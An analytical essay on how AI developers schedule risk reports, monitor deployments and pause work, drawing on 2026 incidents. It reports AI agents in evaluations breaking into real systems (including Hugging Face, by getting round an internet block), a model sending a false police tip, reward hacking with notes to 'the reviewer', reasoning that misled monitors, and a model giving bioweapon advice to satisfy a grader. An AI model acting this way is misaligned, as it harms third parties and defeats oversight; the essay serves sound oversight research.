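| SB 53's internal-use summaries | The calendar | Catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund find that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the European Commission's code require. A company can therefore use much of the same evidence for all three, but it still has to meet three timetables. Anthropic also maintains a separate compliance document for its legal duties.

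### Six releases in six months

Suppose a company releases a model on the first day of every month from January to June. The February and May releases are major, and the other four are minor updates. On March 1 its staff also start to rely on a much more capable model that the company doesn't plan to release.

Under a release rule, the company fully assesses every model before launch. Under a calendar rule, it publishes one report on July 1, with a coverage date of June 1. Under a mixed rule, it publishes the same report and also assesses each major release before launch and the internal model within 30 days.

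| Rule | Assessments | Longest wait for a major release | Wait for the internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | None | Four months by July 1, with no end in sight |
| Calendar | 1 | Five months | Four months |
| Mixed | 4 | None | Up to 30 days |

A calendar rule with reports every three months would produce two assessments and cut the longest wait to two months. The wait is that short partly by luck, because the February release comes before the first report's coverage date. With a 30-day gap between coverage and publication, the wait could be almost four months for a model released just after a coverage date.

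The number of assessments is a poor guide to the amount of work. Suppose a full assessment takes 30 person-weeks, checking that an update is minor takes three, and writing a company-wide report takes 20. The release rule takes 6 × 30 = 180 person-weeks. The calendar rule takes 90 for full assessments of the three important models, 12 for checks of the four minor updates, and 20 for the report, or 122 in total. The mixed rule needs the same tests, but earlier. If each of its three extra analyses takes two person-weeks to write up, the total is 128, about 5% more than the calendar rule.

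These totals understate how hard the mixed rule is to staff. The calendar rule's 122 person-weeks would occupy fewer than five people if spread evenly over six months, but the mixed rule needs 30 person-weeks before each major launch, which takes 15 people if they have only two weeks.

A sensible release rule would also use quick checks for minor updates, as the European Commission's code allows. That would reduce its total from 180 person-weeks to 72, the lowest of the three. The rule would still leave out the internal model, and companies keep strong models for their own use. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

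A rule that ties risk assessments to releases may be even less useful now that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November 2026. During such a pause, a company's internal models can improve a great deal without triggering a release assessment.

### Thorough reports and old evidence

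Critics of version 3 objected mainly to its weaker commitments, but they also worried about delay. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that three to six months is a long time when a company releases a model every two months. At that pace, a six-monthly report would have to cover about three new models. The coverage date can also push the wait past six months. A model released on July 16, 2026, the day after the August report's coverage date, might not appear in a Risk Report until mid-February 2027, almost seven months later.

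This has already affected a major model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the August report, notes that the report's coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. System cards and off-cycle analyses can fill much of the gap, and the arrangement made more sense to thezvi once he understood that these would continue. But they can't entirely replace a new Risk Report, because an analysis of what one model changes only holds if the rest of the older report is still right.

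By August, thezvi (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his early scepticism about periodic reports was wrong. Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, including some alarming problems. He still thought a month had become a long time between the period a report covers and its publication.

The breadth of the report changed his mind. A system card is about one model, so its writers have little reason to look for problems that affect many models or none in particular, such as a contractor platform without a safeguard. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time and judge whether its decisions to use powerful internal models between reports still look reasonable. These duties need a regular schedule because a problem can come to light long after the release it concerns.

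Anthropic can also use the reports to revise its overall judgement. In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, The Next Web reported.

Karnofsky describes some less obvious benefits of an earlier, 2025 report on safeguards. To write it, staff had to gather information from across the company, which showed them where their defences were weakest. Later, when people proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. That reminder works only if staff expect another update. A system card for a finished launch gives them much less reason to think about how a later decision will look.

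Thorough risk reports take staff time to write and check. The first Risk Report was 104 pages long, and the August one was 186. Repetition doesn't explain the growth, since thezvi found almost all of the August material meaningfully new. Karnofsky warns that the staff who carry out such policies are often safety specialists who could be doing more important work. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many hours a Risk Report takes, so outsiders can't compare that with the time needed to assess each release.

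Some evidence takes too long to gather for either schedule. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with dangerous biology, because quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low. According to Anthropic, the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company can't reasonably hold every launch for a trial like this, but it can include the results in its next periodic report, as long as readers remember that the results describe an older model.

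A calendar also gives outside reviewers more time. Under version 3.4, Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. That is twice as long as METR had to test o3, although reading a report is different from testing a model. Launches don't have to wait for these reviews, so thezvi sees little reason not to get one for every report. Anthropic guarantees one only if a report both covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and withholds information that matters to the assessment, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Karnofsky says this is because outside review is still experimental and few suitable organisations exist.

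Williams and Freund approve of the reports, especially their coverage of internal models, but object that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to withhold. They suggest that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. This would suit periodic assessment well because its workload is steady enough to plan for.

### Deciding which changes are significant

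The mixed rule has the shortest waits in the example, with little extra work, but only if the company recognises a significant change when it happens. If the company wrongly treated the February release as minor, a full assessment could wait until the July report, as it would under the calendar rule.

Model 2 is an example of how hard it can be to judge whether a release needs its own risk assessment. According to thezvi, one general capability index put it only 1.5 points ahead of existing models, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone relying on the general index might reasonably decide that Model 2 didn't need its own assessment. But the second test shows a much larger jump, and it seems more relevant to the risk of automated research.

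A series of small improvements is even harder to catch. Four updates that each make a model 10% more capable make it 46% more capable in total, although no single update looks significant. Under Anthropic's rule, staff compare a new model with every model whose relevant risks the company has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Each new card can therefore raise the baseline for the next comparison. The European Commission's code limits this drift, because a model that scores higher than the one already assessed doesn't qualify for lighter treatment. A regular Risk Report also helps, since its writers can look at the whole six months together.

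Timing depends on the company's judgement too, because the 30 days for an internal model start when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, not when staff begin to use it. If that decision takes two months, the analysis can appear three months after the model went into use without breaking the rule. A deadline counted from first use would be stricter, but it would require the company to assess many experimental models that turn out to be unimportant.

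In November 2026 Anthropic changed its view of its own risks without being prompted by a release. It announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

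Both conclusions can be true, but they expose a gap in the policy. The off-cycle rules apply to models that Anthropic has already released or started using internally, so an expectation about future models doesn't trigger an analysis. The policy alone would allow a full account to wait until the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could close the gap by also requiring an analysis when its own conclusion about a threshold changes, whether or not a particular model caused the change.

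Critics also object that version 3 doesn't require a company-wide assessment before a launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant decisions about development and deployment, so thezvi goes a little too far in saying that Anthropic can simply release things. But the policy sets no level of risk at which the officer must refuse, and Anthropic can publish its analysis of an internal model after staff have started to use it.

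Anthropic has since adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, Scripps News reported. If staff assess the model in that time, they will have some results before it starts to influence its successors. But 14 days include only ten business days, half of what the European Commission's code suggests for most evaluations. Unless testers begin during training, the work could be as rushed as it was under the old three-month deadline.

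## Why have some deployments gone unmonitored?

A risk report can cover only the systems its writers think of. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, its contractor platforms had been running without biological-weapons classifiers for nine months. The company later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web.

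Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several other gaps in 2026. An outsider's tip led to one discovery, and a rival's disclosure led to another.

| Gap | Amount of activity | Who noticed | Time to detection | Detection to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor platforms without classifiers, May 2025–April 2026 | 133 million exchanges by about 50,000 people | Unclear | Up to 11 months | Unclear |
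| Contractors' use of unreleased models, spring 2026 | A few contractors | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | Up to several weeks | 90 minutes |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, January–July 2026 | Seven runs that reached real systems | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months | Less than a day for the incidents found in July |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, July 2026 | Three days of intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security tool | Eight days from the first intrusion | A day for the first measures, ten to shut down the last related model |
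| False police tip, July 2026 | One web form | Anthropic | 72 days | Apparently the same day |

### The contractor platforms

Outside vendors hire people to use these platforms to talk to Claude models and rate their answers, which Anthropic uses in training. Over the eleven months, these workers generated roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors and later acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people it worries about.

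The fault was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the classifiers and the logging, so reviewers never saw the traffic. It is unclear how Anthropic found out. The tip about contractors using unreleased models concerned the same platforms and arrived in the same month, April 2026, so one discovery may have led to the other.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had typed on the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

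At ten minutes each, those 92 transcripts would take about 15 hours to read. The review took little staff time because a model did nearly all of it, so it can be no more reliable than that model.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was intensively testing the classifiers themselves. By October 2026, it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of the biological classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Tests like these measure how hard a classifier is to defeat where it is running, so they can't detect that someone has switched it off on a particular platform.

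### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

The incidents in Anthropic's test environments went back further than the company first reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only incidents, and what period and types of evaluation the search had covered.

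On September 9, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found that set, which included the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR. The longest detection time was therefore about seven months, more than twice what the July account implied.

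Irregular, an outside partner, built all the evaluations involved. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and neither company knew. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

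Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it acknowledged in August that it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each run in these incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had many chances to raise an alert before the run finished.

When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident with the malicious software, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated.

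### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That monitoring covered many of its most advanced training runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

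OpenAI's staff nevertheless had several warnings, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out in detail.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop |
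| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and monitoring raised another alert | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a breach | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | The security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff investigated and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

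The alert that led OpenAI to find out what had happened came eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. It came 22 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the sighting in May. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

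Most of what is known about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside review covering only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day evaluations resumed, so it excludes the earlier decisions that matter most to how OpenAI staffs and directs its responders.

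On July 20 OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running and told Hugging Face what it had found. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible, but six days later it found and shut down one more, a little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI apparently had no complete list of where these models were running, even during a company-wide emergency.

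### Real websites and a false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed milder cases, in which Claude models had done things on real websites that they should not have. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms and reaching restricted data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the hacking incidents.

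In the best documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form late on July 18 to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, pretending to be someone who might have information. Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and then stopped the automated testing process responsible, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police on October 7.

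The police had not noticed the tip either. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, only after Anthropic contacted them. A spam filter unconnected to Anthropic had limited the harm. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

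The cause was an omission in the instructions. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The company forbade purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal details and destructive submissions, but it didn't forbid sending ordinary forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

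The process that sent the false tip was built to use real websites, and Anthropic left it available for another 67 days after stopping its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. The company seems to have treated the July problem as specific to hacking tests. If it had checked which of its automated processes could reach the internet, it would have found this one.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that, after the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This gives staff less to monitor but makes the tests less realistic. The change also does not cover internal use, and one of the October cases happened while a researcher was using Claude for ordinary work.

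### Would more people have caught these gaps?

Published accounts give enough detail to judge, roughly, what would have helped in each case.

| Gap | More permanent staff | A team for each release | A complete list of surfaces with named owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor platforms without classifiers | No | Possibly, at the first launch | Probably |
| Contractors' use of unreleased models | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
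| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Only if assigned to evaluations | Unlikely | Probably |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations | Unlikely | No | Partly |
| False police tip | Unlikely | No | Possibly |

#### More permanent staff

Logging was off on the contractor platforms, so a larger team of reviewers would have had nothing to read from them. At OpenAI, on-call staff investigated the alert in June and identified the right evaluation. More on-call staff would have helped only if one of them had given different advice.

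Anthropic's spring security drive did not cover evaluations, even with the engineers it borrowed, and this is the best evidence that the company's capacity was misdirected. When staff searched the evaluations in July, they found three incidents by the following day. Anthropic already had enough people and tools to find these incidents but had not used them to search the right transcripts.

Shortages also played a part. Staff who review samples after the fact often do so because they lack the capacity to review everything. Anthropic's checks on training environments were under strain in spring 2026, and its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

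The effort needed to close a gap once the company knew about it helps show whether the company lacked capacity or misdirected it. For the contractor platforms, closing the gap meant correcting a setting, running a model over old transcripts and reading for a couple of days. Extending OpenAI's monitoring to all the work it had left out takes a great deal of compute for as long as the work continues. OpenAI may have chosen what to monitor partly because it was unwilling to spend the compute to monitor everything, so its gap is the closest of the five to a real lack of capacity.

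#### A team for each release

Most of these activities happened when there was no release to assign a team to. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic had launched Haiku 4.5 about nine months before the model sent the false tip.

Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are a worse case for release teams, because the company regularly runs these evaluations before releases, so the unmonitored activity was release testing itself. The incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, so nobody noticed through several rounds of testing that the partner's environments were open to the internet. People who test hacking ability mainly want to know whether the model succeeded. They have less reason to check whether the test environment is properly isolated, and a team that disbands after each launch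 has less chance to notice a recurring fault.

A release team had its best chance of catching the contractor gap in May 2025, when Anthropic first launched models with these classifiers. A launch checklist that required testing the classifiers on every surface would have exposed the fault on the first day. The launches of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the next eleven months were further chances to catch it. But the team would have needed a list of surfaces that included the contractor platforms, and the February Risk Report suggests nobody was using one.

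#### A list with named owners

A list would have helped most where the fault was constant and easy to test. Anthropic now expects its outside evaluators to confirm before every evaluation that the environment has no internet connection. Someone responsible for outside test environments could have insisted on this check much earlier, and it would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. It might not have prevented OpenAI's, because OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and its agents found a way around the block.

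Naming an owner for each deployment is not enough to ensure that it is monitored. If the owner of the contractor platforms had trusted the configuration, they would have written "classifiers on" in good faith. To verify this, they would have needed to send a test message that the classifiers should block and see whether it was blocked. Likewise, the owner of the web-page tests could have overlooked form submissions, as the person who wrote the instructions did. To catch them, the owner would have had to list what the model was allowed to do and then check its actions against the list.

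Responsibility for monitoring is hardest to settle when a deployment involves two organisations. In August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic had supplied a version without the usual cyber safeguards. A person responsible for monitoring at Anthropic couldn't have watched the institute's systems directly, but could have made monitoring by the institute a condition of access. Anthropic has since asked its partners to monitor their use of its models.

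With an owner at OpenAI, the team that saw the problem in May would have had someone to tell. It is less clear that an owner would have stopped the evaluation in June, since the people who investigated the alert knew its cause but had no rule for when to stop, and they let the evaluation continue. The June alert was real, so if OpenAI's current 30-minute rule had existed and staff had treated the alert as severe, they would have stopped the run two weeks before the breach.

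### Allocation by release, by risk and by surface

Suppose a company has 20 surfaces and 100 person-days a month for checking them. It could spend all the time on whatever it is about to release, give 20 days to each of the five surfaces it ranks riskiest, or give every surface five days.

When safety staff are assigned to each release, they focus on new models, whose behaviour they know least about. Whether anything else is covered depends on the launch calendar. If only six of 20 surfaces carry the new model at launch, the other 14 get no attention, however much people use them.

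Allocation by risk is the most efficient of the three if the ranking is right. OpenAI's ranking seemed reasonable, since coding agents do a large share of the company's work and have access to valuable systems. But an evaluation that asks a highly capable model to hack, with some safeguards off, turned out riskier. People may have ranked it low because it was a safety test in an isolated environment. Anthropic made a similar mistake, and wrote afterwards that a test range containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk.

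A ranking also depends on which harms it includes. Anthropic's August Risk Report still left cyber risks out of its core threat models. thezvi found this odd, although he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to qualify. Staff who based their priorities on that list would have had little reason to rank hacking tests near the top.

Most rankings would also have given low priority to the process behind the false police tip, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and filling in example forms is a dull task. The danger came from the model's access to live websites. A ranking based on model capability would have put the process near the bottom, and giving equal weight to that access would have moved it much higher.

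Dividing time equally among surfaces avoids these errors but wastes time on surfaces that hardly matter. If the public API needs 20 days of work a month, an equal share gives it only five. A compromise is to spend one day a month on every surface and allocate the other 80 days by risk. If the five riskiest surfaces share those 80 days, each gets 17 days instead of 20, which is 15% less, and the other 15 surfaces still get a basic check.

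One day is enough to check whether people still use the surface, whether its records reach the monitoring system, whether its safeguards respond to a test, and who can shut it down. It isn't enough to read many transcripts, but finding the serious gaps at Anthropic didn't require that. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July search had reached real systems, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. A single test of the internet connection in the right environment could have revealed the fault behind all six.

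### Testing the ranking with random checks

A company that can't check every surface each month can check a random sample of the low-ranked ones. Staff shouldn't choose the sample themselves, because they would probably rely on the same beliefs that produced the ranking.

Suppose 15 of the 20 surfaces rank too low for regular monitoring, and one of them has a lasting fault, such as a disabled classifier. If staff check three of the 15 at random each month, they have a one in five chance of finding the fault in any given month and a 91% chance of finding it within eleven months. If they instead shuffle the 15 surfaces and check three a month until they finish the list, they are certain to find the fault within five months, and on average they find it in the third.

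Random checks also show whether the ranking works. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations each from the high-ranked and low-ranked surfaces. If they find five problems in each group, the ranking isn't separating risky surfaces from safe ones, and the company should move some of its monitoring to the low-ranked ones.

If reviewers find five problems in the first group and none in the second, the ranking looks better, but 1,000 clean conversations don't prove that the low-ranked surfaces are safe. The true rate of problems there could still be as high as 0.3%, compared with about 0.5% on the high-ranked surfaces. If the low-ranked surfaces carried ten times as much traffic, they could produce six times as many problems. Reviewers would need a larger sample to rule that out, and would also have to consider how serious each problem was.

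The nearest published example of such a test is Anthropic's second search, which it ran after finding the January incident. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is fairly good evidence that the worst cases of this kind happened in cybersecurity evaluations.

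The search was thorough, but it looked only for signs of internet access, so it would not have found another platform with its classifiers switched off. It also relied on a model's judgement, and Anthropic knows that a model's reasoning can mislead monitors. A random check that uses the same monitor as everything else will miss the same problems, so people should read some of the sample themselves.

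Random checks can't cover a surface that isn't on the list. Anthropic wrote that the contractor gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us", and it disclosed the gap partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault. The Next Web reported that no rival had by then published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have better lists or may not have looked for gaps.

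Every use of a model consumes compute, so a company can look for missing surfaces by comparing the compute its models used with the activity its monitors recorded, and investigating any difference. The comparison would have to be fairly detailed. If the company handled 50 million exchanges a day, the 400,000 from contractors would be less than 1% of the total, and someone comparing only the totals could easily mistake the missing records for a rounding error. The comparison also wouldn't have revealed the open internet connection in Irregular's environments, because Anthropic already had those transcripts and hadn't searched them.

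## Can people be moved to safety work when something goes wrong?

A company that finds a gap in its safety work needs people to close it, but most of its engineers are already assigned to other work. It can move some of them temporarily, or slow the work that needs checking until the existing safety staff catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed work in 2026, and Anthropic also moved many people.

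### Anthropic's reassignment in spring 2026

Anthropic's reassignment began in early April, almost four months before the company disclosed the intrusions from its cybersecurity evaluations. Readers could easily mistake this order because Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the reassignment alongside the pauses that followed those incidents, as if the reassignment were still under way.

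Anthropic says its security team started the effort because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring couldn't handle. The company was also adding infrastructure so quickly that it no longer thought security could operate at a fixed capacity. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

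Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left reinforcement learning or pretraining (the first stage of training) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features and surfaces. By early summer, most teams had met the exit criteria for returning to their old work. If the product engineers stayed for ten weeks on average, they supplied about 1,500 person-weeks, or 29 person-years, of work. Anthropic could hardly have hired that many people and had them working within April.

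Exit criteria make a team's return depend on results instead of a date. This is useful because managers want their engineers back as soon as the sense of emergency fades. Anthropic hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

The company says it cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations. It also improved its ability to see unexpected behaviour on its machines. It gives no figures for these changes and acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

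Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparison showing what moving staff achieved. Anthropic's security probably improved, but the company was also pausing new features, which would have reduced the number of new flaws even if nobody had moved. A useful comparison would measure how quickly teams that joined the effort early and teams that joined late fixed similar flaws.

### The cost of learning a new job

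The best-known argument against borrowing staff comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the work, experienced staff have to stop and teach them, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. The number of pairs of people who might have to coordinate rises from 190 in a group of 20 to 1,770 in a group of 60.

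How much this matters depends on how long the emergency lasts. Suppose a company has 20 experienced safety engineers and borrows 40 others. For four weeks, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up a quarter of an experienced engineer's time. After that, each newcomer does three quarters as much work as an experienced engineer. The last column of the table shows the result if the newcomers did most of their training beforehand and need only one more week.

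| Length of the emergency | Work done by the 20 alone | With 40 untrained newcomers | With 40 trained newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 40 person-weeks | 20 | 60 |
| 6 weeks | 120 | 140 | 260 |
| 12 weeks | 240 | 440 | 560 |

In a two-week emergency, the untrained newcomers halve the work done. They make up for the lost time after a little over five weeks, and the trained newcomers after about nine days. If the company instead borrowed 80 untrained people, teaching them would take all the time of the 20 experienced engineers, and nobody would do any safety work for a month.

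Research on software projects supports a weaker version of Brooks's claim. *The Dynamics of Software Project Staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) simulated a real project and found that adding people late always raised the cost but didn't always delay completion. *Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) measured how long developers took to become productive. The number of tasks they completed each month levelled off within a few months on small and medium projects, but kept rising for up to a year on a large one. When adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising after three years. Four weeks may therefore be optimistic for someone learning an unfamiliar system, although AI coding tools have probably shortened the learning time since 2010.

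Anthropic's spring effort avoided some of these problems. Its engineers already knew the company's systems, and much of the work involved tightening settings and removing old services, which separate teams can do without much coordination. Anthropic set exit criteria for each team, which suggests that whole teams moved together, so people didn't have to learn to work with strangers. The effort also lasted two or three months, long enough to justify a few weeks of learning.

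Borrowed product engineers would be much less useful for deciding whether an agent's behaviour amounts to misconduct, or whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that needs more of that expertise within days must either have already trained people for it or reduce the amount of work its experts have to judge.

### Slowing the work that needs checking

Slowing the work that needs review helps immediately because nobody has to learn a new job. Suppose researchers produce 100 training environments a week and reviewers can check 80. After 16 weeks, 320 environments are waiting. If the company hires enough reviewers to check 120 a week, clearing the backlog takes another 16 weeks. If it stops accepting new environments, the original reviewers clear the backlog in four weeks.

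If nothing else changes, though, the backlog will be just as large 16 weeks after the company starts accepting environments again. The company has to use the break to speed up review or reduce the number of faulty environments.

#### Anthropic's freeze

Anthropic had already tried a smaller remedy in February 2026, when it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to exploit its reward. For example, it left notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Engineers resumed training from an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments that had encouraged the behavior.

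By spring the problems were too widespread to fix one at a time. The review system couldn't keep up, and Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. The company traced this to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

In April it therefore stopped all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying system and the review process, and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. This was a good use of staff who don't normally do safety work, because they knew the environments better than any reviewer. Every repaired environment needed a new certification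 before it could be used in another training run.

The freeze gave Anthropic time to find and repair the problems in the more than 10% of environments it flagged. But some flawed environments went undetected, and human reviewers wrongly cleared others. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Hiring more reviewers without changing the criteria might have sped up the reviews but led to the same mistakes.

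Anthropic later trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that were vulnerable to cheating, to find out how such flaws can affect a model. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

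This is good evidence that Anthropic was right to worry about its environments. It is weaker evidence about how much the freeze helped, because all 80 environments in the experiment were vulnerable, while Anthropic flagged somewhat more than 10% of those in its production mix. To measure the freeze's effect, Anthropic would have to train one model on the pre-April mix and another on the repaired mix.

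#### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed down more abruptly, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says it immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume.

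The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. When the company described the pause on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that still had to move to more secure environments. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that customer-facing work and other research continued. OpenAI had therefore slowed research while continuing product work, whereas Anthropic had moved researchers and paused most new product features in the spring.

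Restarting one job at a time lets low-risk work resume early, but someone has to review each job, so a company with few qualified reviewers will restart slowly. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. That order matters because a general pause can also stop the research a company needs to restart safely.

A pause can free computing power as well as time. OpenAI used its models to search for misconduct in millions of records from past training and evaluation, and experts told Forlini that the computing for its investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company that has paused a large training run could use those chips for a similar search. It can move chips between jobs much faster than it can retrain people, provided its staff have already built the software for the investigation.

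Companies made several other pauses in 2026, with different conditions for restarting.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production training environments | Roughly a month | Repair and certification of flagged environments |
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks, with the largest run held longer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
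| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks for most | A live monitor, or manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No end date at the announcement | A confirmed fix and further red-teaming |

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops. A company that expects this can decide in advance which work to stop, who will review it and what evidence they will need before restarting. It can also leave spare time in its training schedule, so that an unplanned pause doesn't automatically reduce the time for testing before the next launch.

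### Deciding who can stop a run

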